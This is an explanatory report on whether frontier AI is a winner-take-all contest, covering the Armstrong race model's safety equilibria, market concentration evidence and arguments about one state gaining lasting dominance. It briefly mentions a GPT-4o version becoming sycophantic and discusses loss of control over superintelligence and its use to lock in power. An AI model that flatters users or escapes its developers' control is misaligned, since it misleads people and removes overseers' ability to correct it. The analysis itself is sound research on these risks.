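# Winner-take-all dynamics in frontier AI and the races they drive

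## The thesis and the race model behind it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the two states in most discussions of an AI race are the United States and China. The winner-take-all thesis holds that the company or state that leads in frontier AI gains far more than the runner-up, even if the runner-up is close behind. Strictly, a contest is winner-take-all when the winner gets nearly the whole reward, and winner-take-most when the runners-up keep a meaningful share.

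People who hold the thesis have different prizes in mind. The leading company might take most of the customers and with them most of the profit. A state or company might gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. Or the winner might achieve lock-in, making its rule or values very hard to reverse.

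The argument that a winner-take-all prize leads to danger has several steps, and any of them could be wrong even if the others are right. The argument is that the leader gains far more than the runner-up, and that the contenders believe this. They can move faster by doing less to ensure safety, for instance by cutting short the testing of a new system. They therefore race, meaning that they develop AI faster and less safely than they would without rivals. The winner ends up with so much power that nobody else may be able to check it.

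Belief in the prize is easy to document. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) quote Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI will be "the ruler of the world". In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing, or deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up. The signatories wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. This is a weaker claim than that the winner takes all, because it implies only that falling behind does some harm, which could be much less than losing everything.

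Some testimony also suggests that companies trade safety for speed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites the safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 and complained that release schedules were taking precedence over safety protocols. The size of the prize is more open to dispute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) replies that Amodei mostly asserts this rather than demonstrating it, and asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last.

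### The set-up

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model the middle of the chain mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). They take the prize as given and work out how much safety the contenders will give up to win it. The paper first appeared as a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and *AI & Society* published the journal version in 2016.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely. Each chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone.

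The number µ measures how much ability counts compared with recklessness. A team gains one point of score by dropping every precaution, while ability alone can put the most able team µ points above the weakest. If µ is small, almost any team can win by taking risks, and when µ is near 0, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

A team gets a payoff of 1 for its own success, 1 − e for a rival's success and 0 for a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity. It runs from 0, where a team does not care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

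Enmity, e, is the gap between the payoffs for first and second place. At e = 1 the loser of a perfectly safe race gets nothing, which is winner-take-all in the strict sense. At e = 0.5 the loser gets half as much as the winner. The mathematics is the same whether the gap comes from hatred, market share or fear of domination. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows this by adding a pledge that the winner will give part of its prize to good causes. The teams then behave exactly as if enmity had shrunk. If they value the donations as highly as their own winnings, giving away half the prize reduces an enmity of 1 to 0.5. The pledge changes nothing if they value the donations no more than a disaster.

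Teams act on the e they believe in, so an imaginary prize produces the same race as a real one. A lead that brings ten years of profit differs from one that disappears in six months only in the e it produces. Because disaster is the zero of the scale, e also depends on what a team thinks it would lose in a disaster. A company that counts only its own profits could plausibly put e near 1, since bankruptcy and catastrophe both leave it with nothing. A chief executive who also counts the lives lost should put it much lower. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) make a similar point in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where the two firms in their model would find it easier to hold back if they took any of society's losses into account.

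### The equilibrium when nobody knows who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. They suggest that real teams might reach one step by step, as each reduces its safety precautions a little in response to the others.

Their simplest case assumes that no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. They thought this was close to the state of AI research when they wrote, because groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Since the teams are in identical positions, they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

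Now suppose one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its score rises by ε, and its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, compared with losing to an equally safe rival, is worth s − (1 − e)s, which is es. So the cut brings an expected gain of εes/µ. The cost is an extra risk ε of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Those have probability 1/n, so the expected cost is ε/n. At equilibrium the two are equal:

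es/µ = 1/n, and therefore s = µ/(en).

This holds when µ < en. If µ is at least en, a team does not benefit from cutting safety even when it starts from full safety, so every team chooses s = 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

Suppose two teams, with µ = 1.5 and e = 1, both start at full safety (s = 1). If one team lowers its safety to 0.99, its better chance of winning adds about 0.0067 to its expected payoff, and the added risk subtracts 0.005. Both teams therefore cut safety until they reach s = 0.75, where the chance of disaster is 25%. Each team's expected payoff is then 0.375, compared with 0.5 if both had stayed at full safety. An agreement to stay there would make both better off, but either could gain by breaking it.

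This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. In *Against Racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) identify that dilemma as central to the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive work. They reject the case, partly because they think racing makes opponents more likely to race and may bring smaller rewards than racers suppose.

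In the Armstrong model, whether teams face a dilemma depends on the size of the reward for winning. With e = 0.5, the same cut from full safety gains a team only 0.0033 and loses it 0.005, so no team cuts safety and the risk is zero. For two teams at µ = 1.5, the turning point is e = 0.75, so teams that know nothing about their capabilities take full precautions as long as the loser keeps at least a quarter of the value.

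### When teams know their capabilities

Suppose next that each team knows its own capability, x, but not anyone else's. Its equilibrium safety is

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

up to the maximum of 1. Weak teams gamble because they would probably lose otherwise, and strong teams can afford more care. The probability of disaster is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) when µ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)^n / ((n + 1)µ^n) when it is not.

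With two teams and e = 1, each team sets its safety at half its capability. When µ = 1.5, the winner's capability averages 1, so its safety averages 0.5 and the risk is 50%. Even a team with the maximum capability of 1.5 chooses a safety of only 0.75, the level every team would have chosen in ignorance.

If all capabilities are public, what matters is Δ, the gap between the top two. Call the leader's safety s_top. To overtake, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s_top − Δ, which is then roughly its payoff. By losing, it gets (1 − e)s_top. Overtaking stops being worthwhile once e × s_top is no greater than Δ, so the leader can afford

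s_top = Δ/e,

again up to 1. A leader far ahead can be careful, while one with a rival at its heels cannot. The probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ < e. When µ is at least e, the cap on safety adds a further term, (µ − e)^(n+1) / (e(n + 1)µ^n).

These are the risks of disaster at µ = 1.5:

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | about 52% |
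| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | about 30% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | about 75% |

Nobody has measured µ for AI, so these figures are comparisons, not forecasts. Letting the loser keep half the value lowers the risk in every column, but removes it entirely only when teams have no information. Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every column. With no information, a team among five suffers from its own recklessness only in the one case in five where it would have won anyway, so it loses little by being reckless. With public information, the average gap between first and second falls from 0.5 with two teams to 0.25 with five, so the leader takes fewer safety precautions.

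More teams can also lower the risk, but only when information is private and capability matters a great deal. A disaster then usually happens only if the winner is weak, and the winner is weak only if every team is, which is less likely with five teams than with two. At e = 0.5 and µ = 3, the risk calculated from the formula is still lower with two teams (8%) than with five (17%). At µ = 5 the order is reversed, with a risk of 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five, but by then the danger is already small.

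### Why information can make things worse

In this model, ignorance is never more dangerous than private or public information, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that does not know whether it is strong or weak has no special reason to gamble. A team that knows it is weak does gamble, and if every team's strength is public, evenly matched teams gamble too. The table shows that whether private or public information is more dangerous depends on enmity. Public information is slightly more dangerous at e = 1 and slightly less dangerous at e = 0.5. For large µ, private information is safer, because it is much rarer for all the teams to be weak at once than for two of them to be close in strength.

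This result depends on the highest score always winning. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, two states instead win with probabilities that depend on the difference in their scores, and a parameter m, which they call decisiveness, sets how much that difference counts. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows without limit the model becomes the Armstrong model. Knowing nothing remains at least as safe as private knowledge for every m, but public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In the case they plot, with µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous of the two at m = 6.

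Greater decisiveness also usually raises the risk. So "winner-take-all" covers two things that need not go together: how little second place is worth, and how reliably a small lead wins the race.

Their historical cases illustrate the argument but don't test it. One shows how a mistaken belief can speed up a race. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built fast to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

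The advice to keep teams uninformed about their rivals looks even worse when a race lasts long enough for rivals to respond to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can speed up unnoticed and build a lead before its rival reacts. In a single-round race, a team can use information about a rival only to judge how close that rival is, but in a longer race it can also use it to detect cheating.

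### What the model assumes

The model has only one round, so each team chooses its level of safety once and never revises it as the danger becomes clearer. A real company could spend more on safety after a frightening test result, or less after a rival's release. Speed also has no value in the model except for winning. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) gives companies a separate reason to hurry, because moving faster brings their profits sooner. Gan can therefore ask how much of the haste comes from the contest itself.

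In the model, the first success settles everything, so a team close behind can't overtake the leader later or wait and learn from its mistakes. Whether a team can catch up matters for safety as well as profit. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that when competitors are only moderately adversarial, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

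Every loser gets the same payoff, 1 − e, after a safe success, whether it finished a close second or last of five. The model therefore cannot represent a market in which the second company does well and the fifth fails. The losers' precautions also have no effect on the outcome. When Emery-Xu and colleagues changed this so that they did, the race became more dangerous.

Finally, the model caps e at 1, so no team considers a rival's victory worse than a disaster, though some governments might. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that, if falling behind seemed unacceptable, officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive work). Armstrong and colleagues mention enmities above 1 but leave them aside. The reasoning behind their no-information formula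 still holds for those values, and setting e to 1.5 doubles the two-team risk in the example from 25% to 50%.

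## Whether the leading company takes most of the market

The most obvious prize for a company is profit. In the Armstrong model, the danger depends on how much less second place is worth than first, so it matters whether the runner-up in frontier AI would still make good money or go out of business.

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue on economic grounds that one firm could come to dominate the market. When they wrote their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model and OpenAI had most of the sales. They had to revise their account of the market because by November 2024, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4, and OpenAI's best model had only about a 55% chance of beating Google's in a side-by-side comparison.

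They worry that this competition is a phase. The digital platforms of the early 2000s also went through years in which many rivals lost money, until most gave up and the survivors earned the monopoly profits that had attracted everyone. Low prices and heavy losses therefore don't settle whether one company will take most of the market, because a market about to tip can have both.

### Training costs and natural monopoly

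A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more firms could. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, the condition for two firms is

C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2).

One AI firm seems able to serve the whole market at a lower total cost than two could, because training a model costs a lot and using it costs little. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and 20 cents for each task it performs. One firm doing 10 billion tasks spends $3 billion. Two firms doing half each spend $4 billion between them, because they pay for training twice. At 100 billion tasks, one firm spends $21 billion and two spend $22 billion. The saving from having a single firm falls from 25% to under 5%, and a rival with a slightly better product could overcome that.

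Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, rely heavily on this ratio. They put the cost of training GPT-4 at about $100 million and cite speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion. They compare these costs with perhaps $5 billion for running ChatGPT and more than $13 billion in expected revenue for 2025. They add that the condition can fail when a producer reaches capacity. If one factory can make all the ping-pong balls the world wants, a second is a waste, but once the first reaches capacity, a newcomer may be able to build the next one more cheaply than the incumbent. The point about capacity applies less well to AI, because a company can copy a trained model onto as many chips as it can get, and a rival would have to find its chips in the same market.

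Staying at the frontier also costs more than one training run, since a company has to pay for researchers, failed experiments and the next model. Goldstein and Salib attribute the frontier companies' losses to this kind of investment, but the cost recurs for as long as a company must keep releasing better models. According to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate. Some of that computing will serve customers, which is not a fixed cost, but the bill is still much larger relative to revenue than one would expect from Goldstein and Salib's figures.

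Korinek and Vipra are more concerned with how fast costs grow. Spending on computing for frontier models roughly tripled every year over the 15 years they consider. Unless the market grows as fast, it can support fewer and fewer firms, and they left open whether costs or the market would grow faster. So far demand has kept up, at least for Anthropic. AP describes its revenue as growing 13 times to $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that growth slowed to about 47% in that quarter. Even that rate would more than quadruple revenue if sustained for a year, although some of the growth may have come at rivals' expense.

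### User data and habit

More users also generate more data, which can improve the model and attract still more users. Korinek and Vipra take this feedback loop seriously but don't think user data is the main source of improvement. They also cite a result by the economist Joshua Gans that the loop can favor the firm that is behind if each additional batch of data helps much less than the one before.

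Goldstein and Salib argue that user data is now almost irrelevant. Developers make most of their progress through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems many times and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. Engineers build the problems and the virtual environments, so a company with few users can train models this way too. Too much training on users' preferences can also make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o became sycophantic.

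This is a good argument against the data loop but a weaker one against concentration, because good environments cost money, which gives richer companies an advantage. Goldstein and Salib also concede that user data could matter again. For example, a model learning to do an electrician's work might have to watch real jobs and direct a person doing the work.

Habit is another possible barrier. Korinek and Vipra think that user inertia makes it much harder to win customers from a dominant firm. At the end of 2023, OpenAI had 39% of the generative AI market, and Microsoft, whose products used OpenAI's models, had another 30%. Anthropic was too small to be listed separately. Less than three years later, its quarterly revenue reached $17 billion, which suggests that habit did little to protect the leaders, at least in those years. But the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, warns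 in its 2026 brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* that as AI agents become embedded in companies' computer systems, security concerns could make switching more expensive and push customers towards bundles from large suppliers.

### Fast following

Fast following means matching the leader's earlier results some months later at much lower cost. Goldstein and Salib's main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in late 2024 reported training its V3 model for just over $5 million. V3 was far better than GPT-4, the best model of 2023, which had cost over $100 million. Critics object that the $5 million excludes the research that made the low cost possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure for GPT-4 excludes research too, and that anyone can now repeat what DeepSeek did. Their reply holds for a company that only wants to copy old results, but not for one trying to take the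 lead.

They give two reasons to expect fast following to continue. First, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a model to a given level halves about every eight months. If the cost of laying railway track had fallen like that, they argue, the first railway's head start would not have mattered for long. Second, extra computation brings diminishing returns. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, calculate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training computation. At that rate, a model trained with a tenth of the leader's computation would make only about 43% more errors than the leader's model.

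Followers catch up quickly. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days from when a public proprietary model first reached a given score to when a major open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, was released with the same score. The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. It was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which was the best open-weight model in early December 2026. By then its lag had grown to 93 days, because the count continues until the next open-weight release. The real lag may be longer, since companies could have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The lag also varies by field. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it at six to seven months in cybersecurity.

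The value of a two-to-six-month lead depends on how fast AI is improving and on what customers will pay for. If AI improves twice as fast, a three-month lead means twice as large a gap in capability.

### When customers want the best model

Goldstein and Salib argue that a company can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that its newest model can do and no open-weight model can. Those tasks could be a small part of the market, or they could bring in most of its revenue.

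Fogelson and colleagues at MIT compare a developer whose spending on computing grows exponentially with one whose budget stays fixed, assuming that both benefit from better chips and methods. Whether the gap between them closes depends on the measure of performance. On any measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, both developers eventually get close to the ceiling and the gap shrinks to nothing. On a measure without a ceiling, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than log log C, where C is the amount of computation. That is extremely slow, so on most such measures the leader stays ahead or pulls further ahead.

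One pair of models can show both patterns. If a model makes an error on a fraction ε of steps, it completes a task of n steps with probability (1 − ε)^n. With some invented error rates, this gives:

| | Leader, early | Follower, early | Leader, later | Follower, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per step | 1% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Success on a ten-step task | 90.4% | 81.7% | 99.0% | 95.1% |
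| Longest task with a 50% chance of success | 69 steps | 34 steps | 693 steps | 138 steps |

The follower's disadvantage on the ten-step task falls from 8.7 percentage points to 3.9, but the gap between the longest tasks the two models can handle grows from 35 steps to 555. Customers with short tasks will soon have little reason to pay extra for the leader, while those with ever longer projects will keep paying.

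Some customers care only about how a model ranks against others, and this part of the market comes closest to winner-take-all in the strict sense. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract that goes to the best-performing model, so a tiny advantage could win all of it even as the models converge. A trading firm that needs a better model than its competitors have may be in a similar position.

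Their result concerns the long run, and even gaps that eventually close tend to widen first. Followers could also take much longer to catch up if leaders keep their methods secret. But the comparison is between a big spender and a developer on a fixed budget, so it gives no reason to expect one of several big spenders to leave the others behind.

The evidence is mixed on whether buyers will pay more for the best model. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, write that Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's top model, is already not worth its price for many tasks. According to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open model three points behind the closed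 leader on one index, at 60% of the price. Yet Anthropic's revenue grew by nearly half in the quarter when these cheaper models were spreading, so plenty of customers thought the better model was worth its price. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats how much of the market "good enough" AI will capture as an open question, which seems right.

### Who is ahead in late 2026

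The OECD counted 9 developers of language models for cognitive tasks in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80%. The number of developers at the price-performance frontier rose from 2 to 8 over about three years, and models typically stayed there for only a few months. A model is on this frontier if nobody offers a better one at the same price, so a cheap model of modest ability can qualify. The count therefore doesn't measure how many companies are competing to build the most capable AI. Despite the increase in developers, the OECD still calls the market highly oligopolistic.

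Customers' bills also don't necessarily fall with prices. The OECD's index measures the price per token, the small unit of text in which companies bill for AI, and agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do. For a fixed level of performance, though, Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of October 8, describes the fall in price as faster than for any other transformative technology in history. At that rate, a company can't rely for long on income from an older model.

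No company has a clear lead. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. A month later two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were nearly tied at the top. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both on tasks from Epoch's own work, and Fable scored 17 points higher. Kan and colleagues, using a different set of professional tasks, ranked Astra first overall but found it bad at software engineering. The previous generation had a similar split. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found Claude Fable 5.1 ahead in software engineering. This supports another of Goldstein and Salib's arguments, that customers with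 different needs can keep several companies in business even if one model is better on average.

Anthropic is near the top of the market but has not been reliably profitable. Nolan reports that it made an operating profit in the second quarter, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. The net loss of $23.3 billion is a less useful measure of the business because most of it was an accounting charge.

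Fast following may even reduce the number of leaders, because a company at the frontier may drop out if it can't recover its costs before cheaper models catch up. Goldstein and Salib think some market power is useful for this reason. They draw on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, which suggests that innovation is greatest when firms face enough competition to keep improving but not so much that they can't profit from it. A few leaders earning high profits for a few months might be close to ideal. This is a reason to tolerate a small group of leaders, but it doesn't show that the group will stay larger than one. It also depends on faster progress being a benefit, whereas in the Armstrong model teams gain speed by giving up safety.

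### Chips, cloud services and distribution

Goldstein and Salib leave chips and cloud computing out of their argument, but agree that both look more concentrated than AI models. According to OECD figures from 2023, Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the main chips used in AI, and the three largest cloud providers had 74% of theirs. Nvidia's position was winner-take-most, though it now has more competition, including from Google, which designs its own AI chips.

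Control of these inputs could still decide which company wins the market for AI models. Korinek and Vipra point out that Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and then began developing competing models, which gave it a way to put pressure on OpenAI. Google and Microsoft can also add their own models to office software that people already use. This could win customers even for a slightly worse model, so the market might tip to the company with the best distribution rather than the best model.

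*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible futures, which differ in whether models become interchangeable and how much capital it takes to build one. Suppliers of chips and computing do well in all four. The high valuations of frontier AI companies make sense in only one, where models stay distinct and very expensive to build. Investors therefore seem to expect larger returns than the market for models has delivered so far.

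The chip market looks closest to winner-take-most, and a few very large firms dominate cloud computing. In the model market, a small group of companies keeps trading the lead, and many developers behind them sell similar models cheaply or give them away. This market looks more like a lasting oligopoly than a contest with a single winner, unless AI that speeds up AI research lets one company pull away. A company that comes second may lose little, but one that falls out of the leading group could lose most of its business because it would have to compete with models that anyone can download for free.

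## Whether one state could gain lasting dominance

A state could win far more than market share. The largest prize would be what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which takes more than having the strongest army. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945, yet the Soviet Union stayed independent and built its own bomb. If AI only makes the winner the strongest state, the losers can resist and perhaps catch up, so they have much less to fear from losing.

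Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call the belief that AI could give one state lasting dominance the "dominance doctrine". In this view, AI would take over AI research and the leader's advantage would grow. The leader would then turn that advantage into military and economic superiority and stop everyone else from catching up.

### Whether a lead would grow

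AI already speeds up AI research. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had 11 weeks to review Anthropic's internal data and interview about 15 employees. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimated speed ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

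METR saw nothing that would obviously prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away.

This supports only the first step. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, and a company can double its speed without gaining on a rival that does the same. Suppose a follower repeats everything the leader does, three months later. If both speed up, the follower stays three months behind, but those months contain more progress. At ten times the old pace, they contain what used to take two and a half years. A lead can therefore become much more valuable without becoming any longer. To lengthen it, the leader would need something the follower can't get later, such as more chips.

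In a pitch deck quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". It is too early to call this wrong, but in late 2026 several companies were still trading the lead. The feedback loop might also fade if each advance makes the next one harder to find by more than the better AI makes it easier.

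### From a lead to military superiority

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers that could make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

Aschenbrenner's main analogy is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive. If AI research accelerated sufficiently, a lead of a few months might be enough.

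Unlike Iraq, though, China has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner answers that superintelligence could find submarines with better sensors, sabotage missiles with tiny drones and build thousands of interceptors for every missile that got through. His argument depends on something like this being true because, as *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out, a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons has not been dominated. The paper adds that the leap in military power must be sudden, because rivals who see a gradual one coming can match it or attack first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Matthew Rendall, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum) reports that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Nobody can test either view today. The Gulf War shows how much a 20-year lead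 helps in war, but it isn't evidence that AI would produce such a lead.

Armies are also slow to adopt new models. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, writes that the American military can take more than 12 months to certify a model, and cites reports that it planned operations against Iran with a 20-month-old one. A military that slow gains little from a three-month lead. Aschenbrenner's best reply is probably that a superintelligence could shut down an enemy's forces by hacking their computers, without waiting for new weapons.

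### From superiority to lock-in

Even a decisive advantage could be temporary. Amadori and colleagues describe how the winner could make it last by using threats or force to shut down every other AI programme before any rival caught up.

A ruler could use AI to lock in power within one country, which would take much less than world domination. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or join a coup. Aschenbrenner argues that a ruler with superintelligence could replace them with robots programmed to obey, and have AI systems check every citizen for disloyalty. That would remove nearly everything that has ended dictatorships.

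Aschenbrenner mainly fears that China's Communist Party would gain lasting dominance, but he also writes that anyone with such power would find it hard to resist using it. Katzke and Futerman argue that, in the United States, an AI system strong enough to defeat China would also give whoever controlled it unprecedented power over Americans, and that a rushed, secret project would leave the public little say. So an American victory might not protect the democracy the race was meant to defend.

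### Why first place may not be enough

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of an AI race would dominate anyone. They imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. Dominance might require a large gap, such as level 30 against level 15, so a country could come first without gaining a decisive advantage. By contrast, people who favour racing seem to assume that a country that reaches some level will dominate every country below it, even those only one level behind.

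Rivals can also keep the gap small. They can train their own models on the leader's answers (distillation) or steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the top level protects against the most capable states. Aschenbrenner agrees that theft could erase the American lead, and concludes that the companies must quickly secure their secrets. If they can't, racing mostly speeds up both sides. A rival that can neither copy nor steal the leader's model might turn to sabotage, or bomb the leader's data centres.

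AI-driven research could open a huge gap before rivals can respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that even then, a country has a decisive advantage only if someone in it still controls the AI. Faster and less cautious development makes it more likely that nobody will control it.

The argument that the winner might lose control of its own AI lowers the value of winning, but it doesn't show that the gap between the leading state and its rivals would stay small. A government that trusts its own engineers to keep control won't accept this argument, and a country that expects its rival to keep control still has a reason to fear losing.

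### The payoffs of racing and holding back

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the choice in a series of payoff tables, which they revise as their argument proceeds. The numbers show how good each result is for one country, and its rival faces the same choice:

| | Races alone | Neither races | Both race | Holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Adding the risks of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
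| Doubting that the winner dominates | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Adding the benefits of cooperation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing brings a country 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Each country therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Making the race more dangerous, as in the second row, doesn't change this.

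In the third row, a country gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Racing is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still weakly dominant, because it is never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races. If a country expects its rival to race with probability p, holding back is worth 3(1 − p) on average and racing is worth 3(1 − p) + p, so racing is the better choice for any p above zero.

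Only the last row gives a country a positive reason to hold back. There, holding back is worth 5(1 − p) and racing is worth 3(1 − p) + p, so holding back is better as long as p is below two-thirds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. The exact threshold has little significance, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers only as rankings. But their case against racing depends on the rise from 3 to 5, so doubts about the prize are not enough unless cooperation actually reduces the dangers.

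Katzke and Futerman reach the same kind of game by starting from the racers' own assumptions. If superintelligence would let one country disarm another, the other has good reason to attack before the first finishes building it. The country building it can avoid that risk only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, don't know about the project or think they can win themselves. The first contradicts the assumption that states are well informed, the second is unlikely given the scale of the project, and the third means a close race that either side could lose.

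States could also change the payoffs by making racing alone less attractive. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that states deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project aimed at superintelligence, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction. If the threat reduced only the payoff for racing alone, from 3 to 2 in the third row, holding back would be better whenever p was below one-half.

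Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether to recommend that states threaten to attack rival AI projects. As these projects become better protected, bombing might be the only threat left, and one side could bomb the wrong data centre or misread the other's intentions. The threat would also weaken with time, because better algorithms will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that it is hard to picture a state attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. That might change if the research were visibly about to produce a decisive advantage.

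### When catastrophe is worse than losing

These tables leave out the possibility that human extinction would be much worse than a rival's victory. If so, a country might do better to hold back even if its rival raced. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that allows for this. Dung is one of its seven authors, and two others work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

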